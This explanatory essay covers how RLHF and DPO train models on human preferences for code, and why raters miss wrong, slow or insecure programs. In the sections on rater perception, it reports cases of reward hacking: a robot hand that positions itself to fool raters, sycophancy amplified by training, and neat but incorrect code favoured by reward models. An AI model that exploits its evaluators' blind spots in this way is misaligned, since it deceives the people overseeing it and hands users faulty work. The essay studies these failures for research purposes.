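# Training AI on human preferences when raters cannot tell whether the code works

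## How training on human preferences works and what it asks of the rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. A rater compares two answers to the same request and records which is better. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts raters will prefer. AI companies use RLHF to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions.

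Many requests to these assistants are for computer code, which is hard to judge by reading. A program can look finished and still return wrong results, run far too slowly on large inputs or contain a security flaw. Often none of these faults is visible in the code, so a rater who reads the program without running it can reward only the qualities they can see.

The method took its present form when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs using people's comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. They asked for comparisons because people gave these more consistently than numerical scores. They wanted to train systems on tasks that people cannot demonstrate but can recognise when done well. For example, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 900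 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

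### From a comparison to a trained model

The InstructGPT team first had about 40 contractors write demonstrations, or answers of the kind OpenAI wanted, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This gave a reasonable starting model. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of which came from models trained on the demonstrations. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair yields one preference label, which records which of the two answers the rater judged better.

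To get from labels to scores, RLHF borrows a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a number, its reward, and the chance that a rater picks one answer over another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\succ$ means "preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. As in chess ratings, the chance that one answer is preferred depends on the difference between the two scores. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance, while an answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance.

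Nobody observes $r$ directly, so the developers train a reward model to estimate it, usually a copy of the starting model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

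Here $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of labelled pairs, $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. It depends only on these scores and does not include test results or an expert's verdict on whether the answer was right.

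A reward model can predict a rater's choices about as well as another rater can. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons made by four fifths of the contractors, the models predicted 72% of those contractors' choices and 70% of the choices made by the remaining fifth.

In the last stage the developers train the policy, the model that writes the answers, to maximise

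$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for the starting model. This objective uses only the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. A larger $\beta$ penalizes this divergence more. In practice, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make high-scoring answers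 more probable. These steps then repeat.

The penalty is there because $r_\phi$ is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developers want, and is trustworthy only for answers similar to those the raters saw. Without the penalty, language models in training often end up producing nonsense, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's problems.

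The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r_\phi(x,y)\Big)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If one answer leads another by $\Delta r$, training multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$.

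Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss that contains no separate reward model at all. The policy supplies the score itself. Write

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

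which is positive when the policy gives answer $y$ a higher probability than the starting model did, and negative when it gives a lower one. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$ and the other symbols unchanged. Each training step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run than the three-stage method. But it learns from the same preference labels and has the same optimum, so whatever the raters missed directly affects the policy.

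### Quality as the rater perceives it

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Program A is neat, with clear variable names and a comment on every step, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the list has an even number of entries. Program B is cluttered but correct. After reading both, 60% of raters prefer A.

Write $d$ for the reward of A minus the reward of B. For this pair the average loss is $-0.6\ln\sigma(d) - 0.4\ln\sigma(-d)$, which is smallest where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$. Solving for $d$ gives

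$$d = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

in favour of the wrong program. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly will contain this error, because the error is in the labels. Collecting more of them makes matters firmer and no better. With 100 independent labels the 95% confidence interval for $d$ runs from about 0.01 to 0.81, so a developer might still suspect a fluke. With 10,000 it runs from 0.37 to 0.45.

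Policy training can then greatly enlarge a modest lead. If $\beta$ is 1, the odds of A against B go up by half. If $\beta$ is 0.1, they go up by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, about 58. If, of these two programs, the starting model wrote the correct one nine times out of ten, it would write the wrong one about 86% of the time at the ideal optimum with $\beta = 0.1$. These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not forecast any particular model's behavior, because real training rarely reaches that optimum and a real reward model has to fit thousands of pairs at once with one set of parameters. The drift penalty changes how far the policy moves but not the direction.

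A reward model fitted to thousands of pairs picks up features that go with approval across many prompts. Neat code is probably correct more often than messy code, so a reward model that favours neatness will predict raters' choices well. A policy trained against that reward model can then produce neat code that is incorrect. Casper and colleagues describe the same problem with confidence. If the starting model's confident answers tend to be correct, the reward model will score confidence highly and training will reinforce it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) formally derives the condition for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user already believes. To a first approximation, training increases agreement when the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its other answers. Such reward gaps were common in the paper's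 computational experiments, and behaviour drifted in every set-up tested. The reasoning doesn't seem specific to agreement, so it could also apply to neatness.

Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model is trained on raters' approval rather than ground truth, and that a policy can exploit any difference between the two. They describe an experiment in which raters watched flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object in three dimensions. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, because from the raters' viewpoint this looked the same as grasping.

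They also give a numerical example similar to that of the two programs. An option of type A has value 1, which raters always see. An option of type B has value 10, but raters notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise think B is worthless. Raters then prefer A 60% of the time, which gives A the same fitted lead of 0.41, although B is worth ten times as much. A preference label records only which option won, so the raters who noticed B's value could not record how much better it was. Software has many valuable properties that raters often miss, such as correct handling of a rare input.

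*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the instructions given to raters of code for one large public dataset. NVIDIA collected labels on 8,857 coding tasks from people with work experience in software engineering. Besides providing general guidelines, the company asked these raters to check whether the code had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed established coding styles. Raters could search the internet but could not use AI tools. Readability is a reasonable thing to want, but it is also about the easiest property of a program to see, and raters will tend to give it weight when the instructions single it out.

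Working developers' choices lean in a similar direction. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) took about 500 real choices from each of three settings (code completion in an editor, requested edits and chat) and estimated which traits of a program predicted them. In completions and edits, developers gave more weight to explicit and clear code than AI models judging the same pairs did, while in completions the AI judges gave more weight to function and logic. The comparison shows only relative weights, not that the developers chose faulty code, and the developers knew things about their own projects that a judge could not. In a small check on 30 overlapping examples, the majority of a panel agreed with the original user's choice 83% of the time for completions, 70% for chat and 67% for edits, so developers' preferences differ a good deal.

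An evaluation that again asks raters which answer they prefer will not expose the problem. Casper and colleagues point out that it uses the same signal as the training, so the two tend to be wrong in the same cases. Ouyang and colleagues used rater preference as their main measure, but they also ran tests with an independent standard. On a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. This is evidence that training on preferences can improve more than how good answers look to raters, in a domain where raters had some chance of telling true from false.

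### Random error and systematic error

Raters slip. They tire, misread or click the wrong button, and the method copes with this surprisingly well. Suppose a share $p$ of raters would prefer the correct program if nobody slipped, and each label flips with probability $e$, whatever the programs look like. The share of labels in favour of the correct program becomes

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\,\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

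As long as $e$ is below one half, $q$ stays on the same side of 50% as $p$, so the preferred program remains preferred and only the margin shrinks. With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the recorded share is 0.74, and the fitted reward difference drops from 2.20 to 1.05. More labels help here because they let developers measure the smaller margin precisely.

Christiano and colleagues built such slips into their formula from the start. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%. DPO has a similar repair. *Robust DPO*, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it, replaces the loss on each pair with

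$$\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

where the second term is the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. At $e = 0.5$ the denominator is zero, the labels are pure noise, and there is nothing left to learn.

Experiments confirm that reward models can tolerate random errors in their labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomised still picked the better answer in 80% of the pairs on a standard benchmark. Accuracy was 76% with half the labels random, 72% with three quarters, and 53% with all of them, which is close to guessing.

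The error rate in real datasets is less certain. The *Hitchhiker's Guide*, a textbook, puts the flip rate between 5% and 20% in most cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports a much higher estimate, 39%, for HH-RLHF, a well-known public dataset of human preferences. At that rate, a little over a fifth of the original margin would survive. The same paper notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more errors, which matters more for code and makes a single $e$ for the whole dataset a simplification.

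A fault that raters cannot see produces a different kind of error, called systematic error, which raters share and which more labels therefore do not average out. In the median function example, suppose a quarter of the raters spot the mistake and choose the correct program. To the other three quarters, both programs seem to work, so they decide on something else, and 80% of them choose the wrong program because it is neater. The wrong program then gets a share of $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$ of the labels, even though nobody misclicked and every rater honestly reported what they perceived.

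*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the arithmetic in general form. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize, but do not show, that distressing work might shift raters' tastes, and the same algebra applies to a blind spot. If a biasing condition affects a share $f$ of the labels and changes the chance of a given choice by $\delta$, the recorded preference shifts by $f\delta$, however many labels there are. (In the example, $f = 0.75$ and $\delta = 0.8$.) They distinguish this shift in the estimate from the effect of correlation among raters who work for the same vendor under the same rules, which makes the estimate less precise than the number of labels suggests. By a standard survey formula, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

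When raters cannot see the fault in a piece of code, they are likely to judge it by length and fluency instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both among the common sources of error in preference data, because longer answers look more helpful and raters prefer fluent wrong answers. In code, the equivalents would be ample comments, tidy layout and a confident explanation underneath.

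The usual quality control reduces random error but can make systematic error worse. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per task, kept the three that agreed most closely, and discarded the task if even those differed widely. This removes careless raters. But if four out of five raters overlook a bug and the fifth finds it, the filter discards the fifth rater's label as an outlier. Agreement among the filtered coding labels is very high, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but that would be expected whether the raters all judged the code correctly or all missed the same bugs.

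### Whether judging is easier than producing

RLHF relies on raters mostly seeing what matters in an output, on the assumption that judging an output is easier than producing it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) state the assumption that people typically evaluate an AI's output faster and more easily than they could demonstrate an ideal one. This holds for a backflip, which almost anyone can recognise but few could program.

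In theory, too, judging an answer should be easier than producing one, because producing means searching a huge space of candidates while judging means looking at one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that anyone who can check answers can in principle also find them by proposing candidates and testing each, so the difference between the two tasks is the work of searching. Whether that search can be avoided in general is the open problem of P versus NP. However, the argument assumes an exact check. When the judge has only a rough sense of quality, using it to select answers raises their average quality but doesn't guarantee the quality of any single answer.

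Some measurements on AI models support the assumption that checking work is easier than producing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then check their own steps. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a lower bar than it sounds, because a model that approved all of its own steps would judge exactly as many correctly as it had written correctly.

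The assumption that judging is easier than producing is less safe for code, because a request for a program has many correct answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) observes that producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, since one is enough, but a judge must still tell any borderline answer from a correct one. A beginner can write a function that sorts a list, but establishing that someone else's convoluted function sorts every possible list can be hard, and computability theory rules out any general procedure that settles such questions for all programs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) accepts that verification is usually easier, but cites one result on code in which language models were better at writing test oracles, which state a test's expected outcome, than at telling which oracles were correct.

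These results concern AI models, and human raters have other limits. One is that they cannot observe everything that matters. When Christiano and colleagues adapted their robot tasks, they removed the penalties for large torques (twisting forces at the joints) from the reward, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. They could do this because torque was incidental to what they wanted. A rater reading a program cannot see its running time either, but a developer can seldom leave running time out of the goal. Raters also have limited time. The contractors in 2017 needed three to five seconds per comparison, which is too little time to check how a program handles an empty list, a duplicate entry and a hostile input.

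McAleese and colleagues predicted in 2024 that models would soon become so capable that even seasoned experts could not reliably assess their outputs, and they called this a fundamental limitation of RLHF. Casper and colleagues distinguish tractable problems, which better practice within RLHF could address, from fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. They class carelessness and missing information as tractable, and the difficulty people have in evaluating hard tasks even with full information and ample time as fundamental. Unseen faults in code can be of either kind. A rater who can run a faulty median function on a list of four numbers will see the error, but a subtle flaw in a large program may escape a rater who has the code, the means to run it and ample time.

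## What reading a program cannot show: wrong results, slow code and unsafe code

A fault can escape the reader even in a program one line long. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that removes repeats from a list and keeps the remaining items in the order in which they first appeared. An AI model might write any of these:

```python
def version_a(xs):
    return list(set(xs))

def version_b(xs):
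    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out

def version_c(xs):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))
```

Version A turns the list into a set, Python's type for collections without repeats, and back into a list. This can lose the original order, because a set does not preserve the order of its items. On [3, 1, 3, 2] the function should return [3, 1, 2], but in standard Python version A returns [1, 2, 3]. The code still looks right, because a set is the usual tool for removing repeats, and a rater who tries it on [1, 2, 2, 3] gets the correct answer, [1, 2, 3].

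The first test succeeds by luck. Standard Python places small whole numbers in a set according to their value, so they tend to come out in ascending order, and people often write quick test lists in that order too. If the numbers 1 to 3 first appear in a random order, version A is right one time in six. With the numbers 1 to 10, it is right about once in 3.6 million. Python places strings differently each time it starts, so version A can return a list of names in the right order on one run and the wrong order on the next.

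Version B follows the request one item at a time and is correct. Its weakness is the test "x not in out", which compares x with the items already kept, one after another. If all $n$ items are distinct, the number of comparisons is

$$0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1) = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

That is 45 for ten items and 4,999,950,000 for 100,000. At ten billionths of a second each, 5 billion comparisons take 50 seconds.

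Version C uses the items as the keys of a dictionary, which cannot hold the same key twice. Python locates each key by its hash, a number computed from the key, so each item normally takes only a step or two however long the list is. Since Python 3.7, the language has guaranteed that dictionaries keep their keys in the order they were first added, so version C is both correct and fast. A reader who doesn't know that rule could reasonably suspect that version C has the same fault as version A.

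| | [1, 2, 2, 3] | [3, 1, 3, 2] | 100,000 distinct items | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | right | wrong order | fast | one neat line with the familiar tool |
| Version B | right | right | about 5 billion comparisons | a longer program, easy to follow |
| Version C | right | right | fast | one neat line that relies on a rule about dictionaries |

A unit test is a fixed input and the output the program must produce for it. If a rater runs only one unit test, with the input [1, 2, 2, 3], all three versions pass, and the preference label will reflect length, style or familiarity. An experienced Python programmer would probably reject version A on sight, knowing that sets have no order. How much a person learns from inspection (judging a program by reading it) depends heavily on what they already know.

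### What the result depends on besides the code

Version C is correct only on a recent enough Python. Under Python 3.5, the same line returns [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 3, 2], as version A does. Version C also stops with an error if the items are lists, such as pairs of coordinates, because Python cannot hash a list. Version B, the slow one, is the only one of the three that works on such data.

Version C is not fast on every input either. On a 64-bit computer, standard Python gives every multiple of $2^{61}-1$ the same hash, so a hostile user who submits 100,000 such numbers can make version C do about as many comparisons as version B. The ranking of the three programs therefore depends on the inputs they will receive, and the code contains no information about those inputs.

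Larger programs depend more on the hardware and software around them. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) notes that a program may need particular hardware, such as a graphics processor, and exact versions of other software, which are hard to work out from the code and laborious to set up. The developers in that study judged correctness more accurately than speed, and speed more accurately than security. When several processes share data, the result can also depend on timing. A booking program that looks for a free seat and then reserves it will work in every test with one customer. But if two copies run at once and both look before either reserves, they sell the same seat twice.

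### Why speed is hard to measure

Running version B and version C on a list of four items would not be enough to tell them apart, because both finish in far less than a thousandth of a second and the computer's other activity can easily outweigh the difference in their running times.

Timing is unreliable for longer programs too. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) timed 500 pairs of identical programs with a tool designed for precise timing. The ratio of the two running times should have been 1, but it averaged 1.12, and in the top 5% of pairs one copy seemed 1.91 times as fast as the other. Some of this excess comes from averaging ratios. If one copy happens to take twice as long, the ratio is 2 or 0.5 depending on which copy comes first, and those two average 1.25. Still, Shypula and colleagues counted any edit that cut running time by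 more than 10% as an improvement. A speedup of 1.12 cuts it by 10.7%, so the average result for identical programs would have counted as an improvement.

They therefore measured with gem5, a program that simulates a processor in detail and gives the same running time whenever it runs the same deterministic program. Labelling their dataset took more than 42 million simulations. *ECO* (2025), a later project on making AI-written code faster, also uses gem5, which requires extra computation but gives stable numbers.

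Counting the instructions that the processor carries out takes less work, since modern processors keep such counts in hardware. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* for EvalPerf, a benchmark of 121 tasks for measuring the speed of AI-written programs. Counts from repeated runs differed by a few hundred instructions at most, even though many of the computations took billions. The scores of three AI models also barely changed across four quite different computers. But an instruction count doesn't measure running time, because fetching a number from main memory can take a hundred times as long as adding two numbers, and both count the same.

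However speed is measured, the inputs must be demanding enough to separate fast programs from slow ones, and large inputs aren't always demanding. A function that checks whether a number is prime can often reject a huge random number immediately, because half of all whole numbers are even. Testing its speed requires a large prime. Liu, Xie and colleagues had a language model write an input generator for each task, then doubled the input size until a solution hit a limit of 20 seconds or 16 gigabytes of memory. These inputs separated the solutions into at least four levels of speed on 121 of the 342 tasks that had enough correct solutions to compare. The hardest inputs from an existing collection of correctness tests did so on only 25, so a rater could run thorough correctness tests and still learn little about speed.

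Averages across tasks can also mislead. If one model's programs are half as fast as another's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one, it looks faster because its average speedup is 1.495. EvalPerf avoids this by scoring each program on the share of reference solutions it matches or beats in speed. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) trains a model to write faster programs. It likewise counts instructions and compares solutions with one another, because there is often no practical way to determine the fastest possible program for a task.

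### A safety check that looks like the request

Security faults are harder still to notice, because ordinary use may never trigger them. Suppose the request is for a function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". A model might write:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    if path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return open(path)
    return None
```

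The condition looks like a direct translation of the request, and the function passes the obvious tests. It opens "/safedir/notes.txt" and refuses "/etc/passwd", the file that lists the user accounts on a Linux computer. But in a file path two dots mean "the directory above", so the function opens "/safedir/../etc/passwd", which starts with the right characters but leads to the forbidden file. It also opens files in a neighbouring directory called "/safedir_old", and it follows symbolic links, which are entries inside the directory that redirect to a location elsewhere.

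A safer function first works out the file's true location, then checks whether that location is inside the directory. Even this can fail if an attacker replaces the file with a link after the check but before the function opens it, which is the double-booking problem again.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave people this task and others on encryption, digital signatures, databases and text handling. Of the 47 participants in the analysis, 33 were randomly given access to an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web, and two thirds of the participants were undergraduates.

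On the file task, 12% of the assisted group wrote a secure function, compared with 29% of the unassisted group. The assistant often wrote a check on the start of the path, like the one above. One participant asked it for a function that opens a file, told it not to open anything outside the directory, and accepted the faulty check it wrote. The assisted group also gave secure answers less often on the encryption, signature and database tasks, while the results for text handling were mixed.

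On every task, the assisted participants nonetheless rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the unassisted participants rated theirs. On the file task, assisted participants with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those with secure answers did, giving it an average trust rating of 4.0 compared with 1.5.

The groups are small, and the percentages on the file task represent four secure answers in each group. Perry and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for security training, student status and years of programming. The effect of having the assistant just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance over all five tasks (p = 0.056) and was far from it on the file task alone (p = 0.56). The assistant dates from 2022, so the rates of insecure code provide little evidence about current models. The more lasting finding is that people accepted code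 that looked like what they had asked for and felt safer for it. Raters face much the same decision about whether to accept code.

Running the code did not always help. On the signature task, one participant submitted an insecure answer from the assistant after it passed tests the participant had written. The tests checked whether the function produced signatures, but not whether an attacker could forge them.

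Yet the study also offers evidence that readers can see the missing step in the file task if they know to look for it. Two members of the team first listed the mistakes in the answers, and two raters then classified every answer by hand. Their agreement on the security of the file task was 0.875, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

By Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory published in 1953, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given property of what it computes, such as "removes repeats and keeps the order". This holds for any such property that some programs have and others lack.

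The example shows why. Take any program p and put it in front of version C:

```python
def version_d(xs):
    p()
    return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))
```

Version D removes repeats correctly if p finishes, but never returns anything if p runs forever. So a procedure that could always determine whether version D is correct could also determine whether p finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

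The theorem is about all programs at once, so it doesn't prevent anyone from judging a particular one. Version B is easy to prove correct by reading. "out" always holds the distinct items seen so far, in order of first appearance. This is true at the start, when "out" is empty, and each pass through the loop keeps it true, so it is true at the end. That argument covers lists of every length, which no finite number of tests could do. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". It does not cover speed, because versions B and C compute the same thing at different speeds.

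The limits of reading a program are not a reason to prefer testing, because a program can store the expected answers to any finite set of tests and fail on everything else. More tests make an accidental pass less likely, but they cannot rule one out.

### Experiments that compare reading with testing

Software engineers began running experiments on how well people find faults in code long before AI models wrote it. Basili and Selby reported the best-known one in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985), which appeared as a journal article in 1987. They recruited 32 professional programmers from NASA and a contractor, and 42 advanced students in two groups. Each person looked for faults in three programs, using a different technique on each. The study used four programs of 145 to 365 lines, with 34 faults in total. In some programs, most or all of the faults were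 real mistakes, while in others some were planted.

The readers used a strict method called stepwise abstraction, in which they wrote down what each small piece of the program did, combined these notes into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification. In functional testing, people wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code. In structural testing, they wrote tests from the code so that every statement ran at least once, and only afterwards compared the outputs with the specification.

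The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. Reading was also faster, at 3.3 faults an hour compared with about 1.8 for either kind of testing. Reading did better even though the code had no comments and the professionals had more experience with functional testing. In one group of students, reading did about as well as functional testing, and both did better than structural testing. In the other group, the three techniques did not differ reliably.

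Code readers found more mistakes in how one part of a program used another, while functional testers found more cases where the program took the wrong branch.

Even the professionals found only half of the faults on average, though they spent 2.75 hours on each program and believed they had found 75%. Readers' estimates of their own success correlated closely with their real success (0.79), but functional testers' estimates had no reliable relation to theirs. This may be partly because testers overlooked visible faults. Across both kinds of testing, people reported only 70% of the faults that their own tests had exposed in the output. A rater who runs a program has to choose an input that exposes the fault and then notice that the answer is wrong.

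Later experiments found that people caught fewer faults by reading code than by testing it. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, repeated a similar experiment eight times with 455 students in Spain and Uruguay, using C programs of about 150 to 210 lines with seven faults each. Tests based on the specification exposed a given fault 79% of the time, and tests based on the code 78%. Readers took part in six of the eight rounds, found a given fault 47% of the time, and did worse than the testers in all six.

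The scoring explains some of that gap. Testers got credit for a test that would expose the fault, even if they didn't notice the wrong output, while readers had to report the fault. If these testers had missed the same share of visible faults as Basili and Selby's testers, their 79% would drop to about 55%. This adjustment is rough because the two groups were different, but it leaves testing with a much smaller lead. The students were also novices, and experience may help more with reading than with testing. Their success at reading varied widely between programs, and Juristo and colleagues could not identify why.

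The method of reading probably matters too. Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, points out that the readers had no specific technique in two 1970s experiments that found little difference between reading and testing. His own group had success with reading, but the number of defects hardly changed when NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory made reading part of its normal process. A follow-up experiment suggested that this was partly because developers read less carefully when they knew they could test the program afterwards.

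The laboratory then tried a process called Cleanroom, in which developers must read their code and leave all testing to others. On the first project, a system of 40,000 lines, they spent about half of their coding time on reading, instead of the usual tenth. Failures in testing fell by 25% and productivity rose by about 30%, although a single project without a parallel control group is weak evidence. Two developers read all of the code, and only 26% of the faults were found by both. Basili took this as a sign that they were not applying the technique well. The low overlap also means that the two readers often missed different faults, so the second reader was useful. Adding readers helps much less with a fault like the one in the path check if none of them knows what two dots can do.

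## Eighteen developers asked which program is correct, faster or safer

The experiments on reading and testing asked people to find faults in one program. A rater in RLHF only has to choose the better of two, which should be easier because the rater doesn't have to name what is wrong with the worse one. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), Liu and colleagues measured how often software developers choose correctly. They built CodePrefBench, a benchmark of 1,364 pairs of short Python programs. In 1,219 pairs, one program is better by a standard independent of the raters' opinions (660 pairs concern correctness, 352 speed and 207 security). The other 145 pairs record which program developers would rather use.

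### Pairs with a known answer

The correctness pairs come from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of programming exercises with large sets of tests. In each pair, the correct program is the exercise's human-written reference solution, and the wrong one is a language model's attempt that failed the tests. The team took at most two pairs from each of the 542 exercises, and some easy exercises had none because there were no wrong attempts. The labels therefore depend on the tests and the reference solutions being right, although some reference solutions in such collections are faulty.

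For speed, the team paired correct EvalPerf solutions that ranked three places apart in speed, and used instruction counts as the ground truth.

The team built the security pairs from 351 insecure pieces of Python code in a collection called CyberSecEval. A static analyser, a tool that scans code for known dangerous patterns without running it, had flagged each one. OpenAI's model GPT-4o rewrote the code to remove the fault, and the team ran the analyser again to confirm the repair. GPT-4o also reworded the requests, because some of the originals favoured the insecure program. One specified a "SHA1 hash", an outdated method of computing digital fingerprints.

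This third ground truth is the weakest. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) points out that static analysers mostly look for surface patterns and miss faults that depend on other software or on what happens while the program runs. A rewritten program that satisfies the analyser could still be insecure in other ways.

The team shuffled the programs in each category. By default, they also removed comments from the code, since comments do not affect whether a program is correct, fast or secure.

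### What the majority chose

The team recruited 18 software developers. Two thirds had computer science degrees, 95% had programmed for more than two years, and 43% rated their Python skills as advanced. Three developers judged each pair of programs, and the majority view counted. They could also call the two programs equal, which earned half a point, the average score for guessing.

On this scoring, the developers got 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on speed and 59.7% on security. The security score is only slightly above what guessing would give, and most of it comes from ties, because the developers called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure. Liu and colleagues report how much ties contribute to each score, so readers can work out how often the majority was right, undecided or wrong.

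| | Score | Right | Equal | Wrong | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Speed | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

The developers seldom saw a difference in security, but when they did, they were usually right. They nearly always had an opinion about speed, and it was wrong in a fifth of the pairs. If most raters mistake the slower program for the faster one, the reward model learns to score the slower program higher. A tie on security gives the reward model no information about security, and if raters have to choose anyway, as many datasets require, they will probably choose by neatness or length.

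Some mistakes were unanimous. In one security pair, all three developers preferred the version that used Python's "os.popen" to pass a value, such as a process number, to a system command. This function hands the whole text to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, so an attacker who supplies a command instead of a number can get the computer to run it. The safer version used "subprocess.run" to call the intended program directly and treated the input as plain text.

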